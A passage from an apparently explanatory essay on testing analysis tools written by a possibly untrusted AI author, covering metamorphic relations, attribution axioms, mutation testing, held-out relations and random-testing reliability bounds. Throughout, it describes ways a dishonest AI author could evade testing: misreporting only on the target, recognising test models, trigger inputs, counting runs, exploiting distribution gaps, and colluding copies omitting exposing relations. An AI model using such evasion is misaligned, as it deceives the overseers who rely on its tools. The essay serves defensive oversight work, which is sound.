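Each of the four relations rules out a tool that the other three allow, so none of them is redundant. But the equal split among active units satisfies all four on every network and every input. It ignores the order of the units and gives inactive units nothing. Rescaling changes neither the total nor which units are active, so the scores stay the same, and the equal shares add up to the total. The tool is still useless, because it gives every active unit the same score. For example, it reports that unit 2 raised the output by 1, when unit 2 lowered it by 3.

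Other wrong tools in the class are harder to notice. Any fixed weighted average of the correct scores and the equal split also satisfies the four relations. With weights of 95% and 5%, the tool reports (4.8, −2.8, 1, 0), and the difference from the correct scores could pass for a small numerical error. Another tool computes the correct scores, then swaps the largest and smallest positive ones. It reports (1, −3, 5, 0), so the wrong unit appears to be the main cause of the output, and it satisfies all four relations unless two units tie. A programmer is unlikely to write such a tool by accident, but an author that wants to misreport has a reason to look for one.

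### A fifth relation

The equal split suggests what is missing. None of the four relations says how a score should respond when the unit itself becomes more important. A fifth one does:

5. Outgoing weight: multiplying one unit's outgoing weight by a constant multiplies its score by that constant and leaves the other scores alone.

If the tester doubles unit 1's outgoing weight from 5 to 10, the total rises from 3 to 8. The equal-split tool returns about (2.67, 2.67, 2.67, 0), but the outgoing-weight relation requires (2, 1, 1, 0).

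Only the correct scores satisfy both the outgoing-weight relation and the sum relation. Let sₖ be the tool's score for unit k, and suppose the tester doubles that unit's outgoing weight.

1. By the outgoing-weight relation, sₖ becomes 2sₖ and no other score changes, so the sum of the scores rises by sₖ.
2. By the formula for the network, the output rises by the unit's original contribution, aₖ · ReLU(wₖ · x + bₖ).
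3. By the sum relation, the scores add up to the output minus the output bias both before and after the change. The two rises must therefore be equal, and sₖ = aₖ · ReLU(wₖ · x + bₖ).

For unit 1, the output rises by 5, so the score must be 5. Any constant m other than 1 works in place of 2, because both rises are multiplied by m − 1. Both relations are needed because a tool that reports absolute values satisfies the outgoing-weight relation for every positive constant, and only the sum relation exposes it.

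The proof applies the relations to one network and an altered copy of it. If a tool passes these checks on a particular network and input, its scores there are correct. The tester can conclude that the tool is correct everywhere only if they know that the relations hold everywhere. Some relations come with a proved guarantee about untested inputs when the tests are random. Without such a guarantee, the tool may give correct scores on the tested networks but act as an equal splitter on the target.

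The tester could instead apply the checks to the target itself, doubling each unit's outgoing weight in turn. But the resulting rise in the output is that unit's correct score, so the tester would already have the answer and hardly need the tool. Only the correct scores satisfy the relations here because the question is simple enough to answer by experiment.

This stops working for the earlier layers of a deep network, where doubling a unit's outgoing weights may switch later units on or off. The output may then change by more or less than the unit's original contribution, and there is no agreed share to recover. Researchers have instead proposed axioms, general rules that any reasonable way of dividing the credit should satisfy.

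### Correct by the axioms and still uninformative

Bilodeau and co-authors examined two widely accepted axioms for attribution methods, which score a model's input features by comparing the input with a baseline, often an all-zero input or the training data. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus its average output on the baseline, which is close to the sum relation. It is linear if, whenever the model adds up separate functions of each feature, every feature gets the score it would get alone. SHAP satisfies both axioms, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slope along a straight line from the baseline to the input.

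Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for model classes as rich as ordinary neural networks, such methods can do no better than random guessing at some common tasks. These tasks include deciding whether a small increase in a feature would raise or lower the output, and whether the output is sensitive to the feature at all.

Two models with a single feature x show the difficulty. Suppose the baseline is x = 0, the input is x = 1, and model A outputs 2x. Model B's output rises linearly from 0 at x = 0 to 3 at x = 0.5, then falls linearly to 2 at x = 1. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 2 at the input, so completeness requires a score of 2 for the feature in each. Yet near the input, a slight increase in x raises model A's output and lowers model B's. By linearity, the same argument applies to each feature of a model that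 sums separate functions of single features.

The two axioms force a single answer in this example, just as the sum and outgoing-weight relations do for the scoring tool. That answer correctly measures how far the output moved from the baseline, but people often misread it as describing what happens near the input. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a clinical-trial analysis that took near-zero Shapley values (the scores SHAP computes) to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patient survival. Near-zero values do not imply this in general. They also found failures on eight standard datasets, so the problem is not confined to artificial models.

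Exceptions include linear models, which most attribution methods describe correctly, and very small changes to the input, for which the slope at that input is reliable. For larger changes in a complicated model, the researchers recommend defining the exact question and then running the model many times to answer it.

An untrusted author could exploit this without writing faulty code. It could choose a respected method whose scores happen to mislead people about the target, implement it correctly, and pass every test derived from the axioms. A tester who has written down the question the tool is meant to answer can at least check some of the answers by changing the target and observing the target's output.

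Sometimes no function has every property a tester wants. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be at once faithful, stable and complete (meaning that it orders every pair of features). Its core argument is that if two equally good models rely on two features in opposite orders, a ranking that stays the same for both must be wrong about one model or leave the pair unranked. The wider results have a computer-checked proof, but the check confirms only the deductions, not the definitions. A tester who demands all three properties will reject correct tools, and may come to ignore violations that matter.

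### Saliency maps that survive random weights

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly drove a classifier's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced the random-weights check mentioned earlier because they worried that people judged these maps by whether they looked sensible. An edge detector, which marks outlines in a picture without using any classifier, produces very similar images.

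Researchers replaced a network's weights with random values layer by layer, starting at the output, and checked whether its saliency maps changed. In a separate test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a properly trained network. Guided backpropagation and a variant called Guided GradCAM failed the random-weights test. GradCAM and the plain gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel, passed both tests.

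For Integrated Gradients, the test result depended on the measure of similarity. A bird remained visible in the map after several blocks of layers were randomised, and a rank correlation that ignored plus and minus signs stayed high. With the signs included, it fell to about zero almost immediately. "The output must change" is therefore a less definite relation than "the output must stay the same", because someone has to decide what counts as a change.

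Later work showed that the test's result also depends on the data and on how the weights are randomised. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tried that leaves the gradients unmodified was sensitive to random weights, but that results varied with the randomisation technique. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that combined two objects, with a label that depended on only one of them. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test, passed this modified version: it highlighted the relevant object, and its maps for the trained network differed visibly from those for a random one. This may be because, in a picture of a single object, a correct map and an edge detector's output may highlight much the same pixels.

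Researchers can also alter a method so that it passes. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modified two methods whose maps had kept the outline of a bird or a handwritten 3 after randomisation, and the outlines largely disappeared. The change removes a known defect, but it doesn't show that the new maps are right. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still took low similarity between maps before and after randomisation as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees".

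The test cannot support that conclusion. A tool that used the network's weights only to seed a random-number generator would pass, because its maps would be completely different after randomisation. The equal-split tool also passes, since new weights change the total and usually the set of active units.

### When wrong answers agree with each other

The examples so far show that wrong tools can satisfy relations, but not how often this happens when nobody designed the errors. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) provide data on this from tests of three language models. They ran 561,267 test groups, each with a source input and its follow-ups, using 36 relations and four tasks. The models are now old, and include a 2023 version of GPT-4. Because the datasets had labels, they could compare each relation's verdict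 with whether the model's answer to the source input was correct.

| | Source answer correct | Source answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation held | 53% | 27% |
| Relation failed | 11% | 10% |

The relation held in about 73% of the groups where the source answer was wrong. About a third of all the groups that passed had a wrong source answer. The researchers say this happens because a model that gets the source input wrong often gets the follow-up wrong in the same way, so the two answers agree.

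Some relations are almost impossible to violate, even for a model that is often wrong. In one task, the model must decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. Under one relation for this task, if A implies B and B implies C, then A must not contradict C. In about 3,000 groups of sentences, the models almost never violated this relation, although 27% of the source answers were wrong. A model that always answered "neither" would never violate it.

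The overall figure of 27% is probably too high. In the task of naming the relation between two people or things, several answers could be correct, but the researchers picked one at random as the label. That task accounted for many of the supposedly wrong answers that passed. The share that passed was 57% in that task, compared with 13% in judging the sentiment of a text.

In the 11% of groups where the relation failed although the source answer was right, the metamorphic test found something the label could not. The fault would usually be in the answer to the follow-up input. However, some of these failures must be false alarms, like many of the violations that Cho and colleagues checked by hand. Relations and labels seem to work best together, because each finds faults that the other misses.

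### Counting the wrong tools that get through

A tester can rarely list every function that satisfies a set of relations, but can sample them by making mutants, which are altered copies of the program. A mutant that violates any relation is "killed", and the rest survive. The share killed is the suite's mutation score. Testers need to inspect the survivors because some, called equivalent mutants, still compute the same thing as the original program. No general procedure can identify all equivalent mutants, which make up an estimated 5 to 20% of the mutants that testers generate.

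The four original relations catch four of the five wrong scoring tools, a mutation score of 80%. If the list had included twenty more tools, each a different average of the correct scores and the equal split, the relations would still have caught only four, and the mutation score would have been 16%. A mutation score therefore depends on the choice of mutants as well as on the relations. Testers usually generate mutants by rules, such as replacing a plus with a minus, but an untrusted author has no reason to follow those rules.

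Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, measured how much the choice matters when the writer of the mutants can see the tests. They took 542 short Python problems from two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, each with a correct solution and a few basic tests (7.7 per problem on average in HumanEval, three in MBPP). They asked five language models to add one subtle fault to each solution that would still let it pass the basic tests. The models saw those tests in one condition but not in the other. They had one attempt at each fault and could not run the code, though they could reason through any tests they saw. A much larger set of hidden tests then showed whether the fault was real.

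| Writer of the mutants | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, tests visible | 87.8% | 79.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, tests hidden | 12.2% | 23.0% |
| Rule-based program | 4.4% | 5.7% |

The figures are the share of mutants that passed the basic tests and failed at least one of the larger set. On HumanEval, the basic tests killed 143 of the 164 mutants that Gemini wrote without seeing them, but only 4 of the 164 it wrote after seeing them. A tester who measured the suite with the first group would have called it fairly strong. Weaker models showed the same pattern at lower rates; for GPT 4.1 Mini, the share rose from 5.5% to 31.7%.

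Visible tests did not make the faults subtler, and a typical successful mutant still failed about 10 to 30% of the larger test set. But the larger set missed some faults too. The researchers examined the 65 Gemini mutants that had passed every test. One person judged that 49 contained real faults, 9 were equivalent to the correct program, and 7 exploited unclear instructions.

Hiding the tests helped much less once Gemini received feedback. When Kiele and colleagues told it which test input had failed, showed it the expected output, and allowed up to two more attempts, its success rate without the tests rose from 12.2% to 83.5%.

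The aim given to the model also seems to matter. An earlier study included the tests in one of its prompts but didn't ask the model to get past them, and the mutants were slightly worse than those written without the tests. Kiele's group suspects that the missing instruction explains the difference. This fits an author with a hidden aim better than one that just makes mistakes, since only an author with a hidden aim has a reason to search the tests for gaps.

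These results don't carry over directly to an analysis tool, because three or eight fixed examples are much easier to satisfy than a relation that must hold on newly generated networks. Nobody has yet run the same comparison with metamorphic relations. A tester can still use the method by giving a second model the relations and a correct scoring tool for a small network, then asking it for wrong tools that satisfy every relation. Each tool it finds could suggest a new relation, as the equal split led to the outgoing-weight relation. The tester can check that each tool is actually wrong by comparing its output with the known answers for the small network.

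### What the relation compares

Mutation testing is slow because the tester must run the whole suite again for every mutant. Ba, Jiang and Rigger (2025) propose a faster measure, metamorphic coverage. Ordinary coverage counts all the lines of code that the tests run, but metamorphic coverage counts only those that one input of a pair runs and the other does not, since a fault there can affect one output without affecting the other.

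Their example is a program meant to return the absolute difference between two numbers, x and y. It correctly returns x − y when x is larger, but wrongly returns y − x + 1 otherwise. Swapping the inputs 2 and 3 exposes the fault, because the output changes from 2 to 1 when it should stay the same. Adding the same constant to both numbers never exposes it, because the program takes the same branch and returns the same output both times. Tests of either relation can run every line, so ordinary coverage rates the two equally. Metamorphic coverage counts both branches for the swap and nothing for the added constant.

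The researchers tried the measure on database systems, a compiler and programs that solve logical formulas. For 50 of 64 known faults, it counted at least one of the lines that programmers later repaired. It took three and a half hours to compute on average, compared with 52 days of processor time for mutation testing.

Their comparison also shows how little a relation may check. On the databases SQLite and DuckDB, suites of 100 random input pairs ran about a fifth of the code but killed only about 2% of the mutants. If the mutants were spread evenly, roughly nine in ten of those in the code that the tests ran still survived. The same relations have found many real faults in both systems, so relations can find many faults and still leave most of a program unchecked.

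Ba and colleagues point out that a relation can expose a fault even when its metamorphic coverage is zero, and that full coverage doesn't mean thorough testing. The scoring tool is mostly arithmetic and may run the same lines on every network, so all five relations could have zero metamorphic coverage even though each exposes some wrong tools. The measure is more useful for the parts of an analysis tool that branch, such as code that treats different kinds of layer differently. If both inputs of every pair take the same branch, a mistake there may affect both outputs in the same way, so the tester has a reason to read that code or look for a relation whose inputs take different branches.

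## Keeping some relations secret

The tester hides held-out relations from the tool's author and uses them only to judge the finished tool. They make it harder to fit a tool to the tests, but this advantage shrinks each time the author learns a result, as it did when Kiele and colleagues gave Gemini feedback on its failed attempts.

### What the author can work out

A necessary relation follows from what the tool is supposed to compute, so anyone who knows the specification can in principle derive it. In *Dreaming up Metamorphic Relations*, Lascu, Windsor and colleagues describe finding relations for testing compilers and C++ libraries by reading specifications, studying earlier work, talking to experts, and looking for code that their existing tests had never reached.

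Reading the specification was sometimes enough to find a relation. SPIR-V, a language for graphics programs, lets programmers attach a hint that the program probably won't need a memory address again soon. Adding or removing the hint should not change the program's output. Toggling such hints helped trigger several bugs. In another case, replacing a mod b with a − b · (a/b), using integer division, revealed that the logic solver Z3 had wrongly declared a formula satisfiable.

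Language models can derive relations in the same way. In *Towards Generating Executable Metamorphic Relations Using Large Language Models* (2024), ChatGPT read a requirements document, picked out the sentences about inputs and outputs, and derived relations from them. Zheng and colleagues cite later work that also uses source code. An author that knows what the scoring tool should compute could probably find all five relations, even if the tester showed it only four.

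The only secret is therefore often which relations the tester chose. A few relations may depend on knowledge that the author lacks, such as an unpublished fault in an earlier tool, but a tester is unlikely to have many of these.

Hiding the choice of relations still helps. An author may not bother to derive relations that nobody asked for, just as the agents in SpecBench often failed hidden tests that followed from their specification. A more careful author has to satisfy every relation it can think of. For the scoring tool, these include the sum and outgoing-weight relations, which together allow only the correct scores on any network where both hold. The easiest way to pass is to compute the correct scores, at least on models like those the tester will use.

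### Ten relations out of forty

Imagine that there are 40 possible relations, of which a tool satisfies 36. The tester draws 10 at random, and checks each one well enough to notice any violation. The tool passes only if all four of the relations it violates are among the 30 that the tester did not draw:

P(pass) = (30 · 29 · 28 · 27) / (40 · 39 · 38 · 37) ≈ 0.30

If the author had known which 10 relations would be checked, it could have violated the other 30 and still been certain to pass. Drawing 20 relations instead of 10 lowers the chance of passing to about 5%, and checking all 40 lowers it to zero. When the checks take little time or compute, the tester should run all 40 unless they want to save some for a later version.

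Secrecy doesn't help against a tool that satisfies all 40 relations, because the tool passes whichever ones the tester draws. The equal-split tool would have passed any selection from the original four relations, and only a new relation exposed it.

Repeated submissions also weaken the test, even if the author learns nothing from them. If the tester makes a new draw each time, a tool that satisfies 36 of the 40 relations has an 83% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The tester should therefore record how many attempts the author has had, including attempts by other copies of the same AI system.

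### What the verdicts reveal

Learning from the verdicts gives the author a further advantage. Suppose the author is deterministic, meaning that it always does the same thing in the same circumstances, and that it learns only whether each version passed. It starts with one tool, and its next tool can differ depending on whether that one passed or failed. The number of possible tools can double in this way with each verdict, so after k verdicts the author could have any of at most 2^k tools.

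This limits how far the author can fit its tool to a hidden set of cases. Each case consists of a relation and a randomly generated network and input, and the tester draws n cases independently. The tool's true violation rate is the probability that it violates the relation in a newly drawn case. The tester wants a probability of at most δ that the rate measured on the n cases falls ε or more below the true rate.

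1. For a tool chosen before the tester draws the cases, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, says that the measured rate is too low by ε or more with probability at most exp(−2ε²n).
2. The final tool may depend on the cases through the verdicts, but it is still one of at most 2^k tools that the author's behaviour fixed in advance. The chance that the measured rate is too low by ε or more for any of them is at most 2^k · exp(−2ε²n).
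3. Setting this equal to δ and solving for n gives

n = (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2ε²)

The counting argument comes from *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015). The argument also applies to an author that makes random choices, as language models usually do, because it holds for every fixed outcome of those choices.

With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, each pass-or-fail verdict adds about 139 cases to the number required. More detailed feedback costs much more:

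| What the author learns | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | about 920 |
| 5 pass-or-fail verdicts | about 1,610 |
| 20 pass-or-fail verdicts | about 3,700 |
| 20 scores, each to the nearest percentage point | about 19,400 |
| 20 reports of which of ten relations failed | about 28,600 |

The formula covers the worst case, in which the author uses both passes and failures to choose its next step. If testing stops at the first pass, the author learns only that each earlier version failed. It could then have reached at most 21 tools after 20 verdicts, so about 1,530 cases are enough. A tester who rejects a tool after a single violation also needs fewer cases than one who estimates a rate.

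A small set of secret relations gives much less protection than a large set of random cases. In the earlier example, a tool that violated four of the 40 relations had a 30% chance of passing. If the tester keeps using the same ten relations, the counting argument's upper bound on that chance rises to 60% after one verdict and 120% after two, so it guarantees nothing after the second verdict.

Even thousands of cases can show only how often the tool violates the relations on networks that the generator produces. If the tool misreports only on the target, it may never violate them on those networks.

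### Holdouts designed for repeated use

Statisticians have studied a similar problem with holdout sets, data set aside to check a result. Dwork and colleagues simulated an analyst with 10,000 training records and 10,000 held-out records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. No method could predict the labels with true accuracy above 50%. The analyst chose 500 attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and combined them into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on the held-out records because the analyst had already used them to choose the attributes.

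Their reusable holdout, Thresholdout, restricts what the analyst can learn. The analyst asks for an average, such as a classifier's accuracy, and the program compares its values on the training and held-out data. If the two values are close, the program returns the training value, which the analyst could already calculate. Otherwise it returns the held-out value with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering. In the simulation, Thresholdout prevented the false result, although the researchers used looser settings than their proof requires.

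The proof assumes that the held-out records are independent draws from one distribution. The number of questions can then grow exponentially with the number of records, but only if few of the answers reveal overfitting. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) notes that the method can handle only quadratically many bad hypotheses. A dishonest author could use up the budget on purpose, but would then receive no more answers.

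Dwork and colleagues also describe SparseValidate, which gives yes-or-no verdicts and stops after a set number of failures. The tool's author learns little from a long run of passes with a few failures, because few patterns are possible. For example, 100 verdicts with at most three failures can form 166,751 patterns, far fewer than the 2^100 possible with no limit on failures. By the formula above, the tester needs about 3,300 cases instead of 14,800.

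Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, studied machine-learning competitions in which teams submit repeatedly and see their scores on a leaderboard. Their method publishes a new score only when a submission beats the team's previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so teams can't learn from small fluctuations. The worst-case error grows only with the cube root of the logarithm of the number of submissions, compared with the square root of that number for an ordinary leaderboard.

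Blum and Hardt tested this by simulating a participant who submitted random guesses and combined the most successful ones. The ordinary leaderboard, based on 4,000 labels, scored the combined entry well above chance, but the entry did no better than chance on the 8,000 other labels. The Ladder's score was only slightly wrong. They also reran 1,785 real submissions to a contest on Kaggle, a competition website, and the two methods produced almost the same ranking. That contest had little overfitting, so the worst case may be a poor guide to how much an honest author gains from the scores.

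The Ladder also assumes independent data, and its simplest version assumes one account per team. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of cases needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. This matters for an AI author because many copies of it can each submit a tool and compare results.

These methods are most useful when test cases are slow to produce, such as models that take days to train. A tester who generates small random networks can draw new ones for each version. None of the methods solves the problem of reusing a few handpicked relations, because those relations are not a random sample.

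### From writing the relations to retiring them

Testers can limit what the author learns by working in this order:

1. **Write the relations without the author's help.** The tester keeps the drafts out of any conversation, shared folder or code repository that the author can read. A coding agent with access to the whole project may find a test file that nobody meant to show it.
2. **Commit to them before the tool arrives.** The tester writes down the relations, the generator, the permitted rounding error and the rule for passing, then publishes a cryptographic hash of the file. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The file should also contain a long random string, so that the author can't check a guess by computing the same hash.
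3. **Run the tests once.** The author hands over a final version, and the tester runs it without a network connection, so the tool can't send the test cases back.
4. **Reveal little.** The person deciding whether to use the tool may need the full results, but the author needs at most a pass or a fail.
5. **Retire whatever the author has learned about.** The tester can keep running a relation after revealing it, but from then on it counts as a visible test.

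Committing to the relations in advance mainly protects against the tester's own judgement. After waiting weeks for a tool, a tester may be tempted to dismiss a violation as rounding error or drop the relation. They can still add relations after reading the code, because violating a necessary relation proves a fault no matter when somebody thought of it. But a pass means little if the tester could have removed the relations that failed.

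If the tester reveals only that a tool failed, an honest author can't easily repair it. One compromise is to give the author a single failed relation and a counterexample and keep the others secret, which leaves the tester with one fewer secret relation. Relations are hard to replace, unlike networks, and Lascu and colleagues call the need to devise them the main barrier to using metamorphic testing. A tester with 40 relations who reveals 10 in each round will run out after four rounds.

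### Relations written by another AI

A second AI system could supply more relations. If each one is an exact mathematical rule, a person can check its proof without trusting the system that proposed it. Leaving this check to an AI seems unwise. In *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Human Expertise* (2025), human experts and a GPT model rated relations that ChatGPT had written. For the more complex programs without AI components, GPT's assessments of correctness were consistently positive, while the experts gave lower marks and raised more concerns about details.

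Checking each relation doesn't reveal which ones are missing. If the second system is a copy of the author, it will probably produce much the same relations, so the author can predict them. Both may also miss the same faults. If they share a hidden aim, the second system could leave out the relation that would expose the misreport.

Using a model from another company probably reduces both risks. In the labelling experiment by Lynch and colleagues, other companies' models seemed much less likely than the Claude judges to protect Claude's refusals. But models from different companies are trained on much of the same literature, so the author may still predict many of the relations.

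To estimate how predictable the relations are, the tester can give a fresh copy of the author's model only the specification and ask it to list as many relations as it can. If its list includes 35 of the tester's 40 relations, the tester should assume the author can predict at least those 35. A short list is weaker evidence, because the model may not have tried hard or may have held some back.

### Tests that laboratories didn't know about

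Medical and environmental laboratories provide evidence about another kind of secrecy, in which the people being tested don't know a test is taking place. These laboratories regularly take proficiency tests, in which they analyse samples whose contents the organiser already knows. In a declared (or open) test, the laboratory knows which samples are test samples, while in a blind test it believes they are ordinary work.

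Parsons, Reilly and colleagues (2001), in *Evaluation of Blood Lead Proficiency Testing*, sent up to 42 certified laboratories blood samples disguised as those of ordinary patients. The laboratories also received portions of the same samples as declared tests. Their results were unacceptable for 4.5% of the declared samples and 17.7% of the disguised ones. In the first phase, 13 of 22 laboratories had significantly different results on the two kinds of test, and seven failed the disguised test overall but passed the declared one. The researchers thought most of the differences were too small to matter clinically, though two laboratories had discrepancies large enough to need further investigation.

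The US Environmental Protection Agency's *National Lead Laboratory Accreditation Program* (2001) reports a similar pattern in the agency's smaller pilot study of laboratories that measure lead in dust and paint. Twelve clients added test samples to their usual batches. All the laboratories had recently passed a declared round with samples from the same source batches. This time, 29 results, or about 11%, were outside the ranges accepted in that round. A minority of the laboratories produced them; for example, three of the ten that analysed paint produced all 11 unacceptable paint results.

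The laboratories didn't know the correct lead levels in the declared round either, so hiding the answers was not enough to show how they performed on ordinary samples. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* suggests some reasons. A laboratory may measure a declared sample several times and report the average, although it normally measures each sample once. People also tend to behave differently when they know someone is assessing them.

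Being watched does not make an analysis tool more careful, so these percentages do not estimate how often such tools misreport. But an author can write a tool that recognises likely test models and treats them differently. Held-out relations are like the declared tests, because the tool's author doesn't know exactly what the tester will check but may still be able to recognise the test models. To get the benefit of a blind test, the tester also has to make the test models look like ordinary work.

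Disguising tests takes considerable preparation. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center introduced blind tests in areas including toxicology, firearms and fingerprints. Before creating any false cases, the centre studied how each section normally received and processed evidence. Someone testing an analysis tool would have to study real target models in the same way, including their size, file format and weight statistics.

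## What randomly generated tests can establish

When a generator draws new networks for every run, the tool's author can't know which networks the next run will contain, even if it has read the generator's code, knows every relation and has seen every earlier run. Random tests also give a numerical upper limit on how often the tool fails. Under strict conditions, that limit holds even if the author wants to deceive.

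### Three thousand passes

Suppose a fraction p of the generator's inputs would expose a fault. One random test misses the fault with probability 1 − p, so n independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, give the complement, 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is the probability of at least one failure in n inputs.

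If p is 0.1%, the chance of passing 3,000 tests is about 5%. So if a tool passes them all, either p is below 0.1% or the tool had at most about a 5% chance of passing. Statisticians call this 95% confidence that p is below 0.1%. For small p, 95% confidence requires about 3/p passes. Ladkin and Littlewood give the same figure in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (2015), along with 4.6/p for 99% confidence. Passing QuickCheck's default of 100 cases gives 95% confidence only that p is below about 3%.

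| Share of inputs that expose the fault | Chance that 3,000 tests all pass | Passes needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | less than one in a trillion | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 5% | about 3,000 |
| One in a million | 99.7% | about 3 million |
| One in 2^64 | almost exactly 100% | about 5.5 × 10^19 |

These numbers don't depend on how many inputs are possible or how long the program is. A tool that scores a thousand small networks a second would finish 3 million tests in under an hour. But in the last row, where the tool misreports only when 64 particular bits of its input have particular values, a tester running a million tests a second would need about 1.75 million years. Cryptography gives reasons to think cleverer searches may not do much better.

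Random tests tend to find the faults that cause failures most often first, so even if the tool is repaired after each failure, each remaining fault takes longer to find. Butler and Finelli, who worked on flight software at NASA, cite an experiment in which other researchers removed bugs from a program one at a time. The program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair, 0.26% after the third, and 0.077% after the sixth.

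### A bound that holds for any author

p is the rate of misreports on the generator's inputs, but the tester cares about the rate in actual use. The two rates are the same if the test inputs come from the same distribution as the real ones.

1. The author hands over a final tool. Its code determines a set F of inputs on which it misreports.
2. The tester draws n inputs from the distribution of real uses. Each has the same probability p of falling in F.
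3. If the tester recognises every misreport, the tool passes only when all n inputs fall outside F, which has probability (1 − p)^n.
4. The next real use comes from the same distribution, so the tool misreports on it with probability p.

The author's intentions affect only the choice of F. The author may choose F carefully, for example by using a trigger, but any trigger is as common in the tests as in real use, so one rare enough to escape 3,000 tests will also be rare in use. An author that wants many misreports is therefore likely to be caught.

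This result is much stronger than anything a fixed list of examples can provide, but it is about rates. In *A Theory of Black-Box Tests*, Torabi Dashti and Basin (2020) prove that someone who sees only a system's inputs and outputs can learn that it does certain things, but never that it does nothing else. Random sampling doesn't get around their theorem, because it can only bound how often a forbidden behaviour occurs and can't rule it out.

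### What breaks the bound

Ladkin and Littlewood wrote their paper because developers kept "plugging in the numbers" from a program's service history without checking that the conditions held. They had honest developers in mind, but a tool's author could also exploit each of these conditions.

The test inputs must have the same distribution as the real ones, and Ladkin and Littlewood insist that "similar" is not good enough. Their example is a program with a maintenance mode, in which it stops doing its normal job. A particular combination of inputs, known to the developer but not to the customer, switches the mode on. If that combination never occurs in the service history but occasionally occurs in the customer's application, a failure-free history provides no evidence about the resulting failures. More generally, if the probabilities that the two distributions assign to every set of inputs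 differ by at most t, the misreport rate in use can exceed the rate in testing by up to t. Suppose 2% of real uses involve a type of model that the generator never produces. The 0.1% bound then becomes 2.1%. A dishonest author can put all its misreports in that 2%, whereas there is no particular reason to expect an honest author's mistakes to fall there.

"Input" has to include everything the tool can read, such as the date, file names and the machine it runs on. In another of Ladkin and Littlewood's examples, a developer had tried to make sure that some software didn't depend on GPS, and assured assessors that it didn't. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. A tester can run the tool in the same sealed environment for tests and real uses, so that the date or a folder name can't reveal whether a run is a test. Sealing the environment won't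 help if the test models themselves look different from real ones.

The tool must also start each run in the same state. A tool that can store a file could count its runs, answer correctly 3,000 times, and then begin to misreport. Starting from a fresh copy each time prevents this. If the tool uses random numbers, its random seed counts as another input, and the tester should supply it in the same way in tests and in use. Torabi Dashti and Basin's theorem holds even when there is only one possible input, because a system that is free to vary its answers may give a different one next time.

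The tests must be independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines reliability claims when tests may be correlated. If a tester makes 100 slightly altered copies of each of 30 real models, and the tool treats all copies of a model alike, the 3,000 passes count as only 30, and the bound is about 9.5%.

Finally, the tester should fix the number of tests and the rule for passing in advance. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, point out that an ordinary confidence interval loses its guarantee if someone stops testing when the result looks good. They use intervals that remain valid whenever the tester stops. Early stopping matters less if the tester rejects the tool at the first failure, because only an unbroken run of passes can lead to acceptance. Repeated submissions are a bigger danger, as they are with held-out relations.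 An author that submits 14 tools, each with p at 0.1%, has about an even chance of getting at least one past 3,000 tests.

### Wrong answers and violated relations

Metamorphic testing is least likely to meet the condition that every failure be detected. Butler and Finelli remark that a tester must decide whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than running the program. Ladkin and Littlewood require every failure to be recorded, including any that another failure hides, but a metamorphic test records only violations of the relation it checks.

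If p is the rate of wrong answers and d is the share of them that violate a relation, the tester sees failures at a rate of p · d. Passing 3,000 tests limits p · d to 0.1%, so p could be as high as 0.1%/d. In the language-model tests by Cho and colleagues, a relation failed in about 27% of the groups where the source answer was wrong. If d were 27%, the upper bound on p would be about 0.37%, which is still useful.

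But d depends on the errors as well as the relations, and a dishonest author chooses its errors. The equal-split tool never violates the original four relations, so its d is zero. It could pass 3 billion tests and still be wrong almost every time, because running more tests can't reveal errors that satisfy every relation being tested.

### One misreport in a thousand

Even if all the conditions hold, including perfect detection, a misreport rate of 0.1% means one expected misreport over 1,000 uses and a 63% chance of at least one. To bring that chance down to 5%, the tester would need to show that the misreport rate is no more than about 0.005%, which takes roughly 58,000 passes.

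If a tool's author is honest, one error in 1,000 reports is probably tolerable, because the error is unlikely to fall in the report that matters most. A dishonest author may need to falsify only that report. Suppose 999 reports concern routine experiments and one helps decide whether a company releases a model. A tool that misreports only that one has p equal to 0.1%, which is within the bound.

The bound is most useful when the same target, or the same kind of target, comes up often. A model that accounts for 5% of uses has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 60 random draws. For a tool written to analyse a single model, the distribution of real uses is a distribution over questions about that model, so the tester would have to sample those questions and be able to recognise wrong answers.

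### What generators leave out

Someone has to write the generator that produces random test inputs, and the obvious generator is often poor. Walkinshaw, Foster and colleagues (2024) say in *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory* that random tests should ideally follow the program's operational profile, the distribution of inputs it receives in use. For an analysis tool, the real inputs are trained models, but the easiest inputs to generate are networks with independent random weights.

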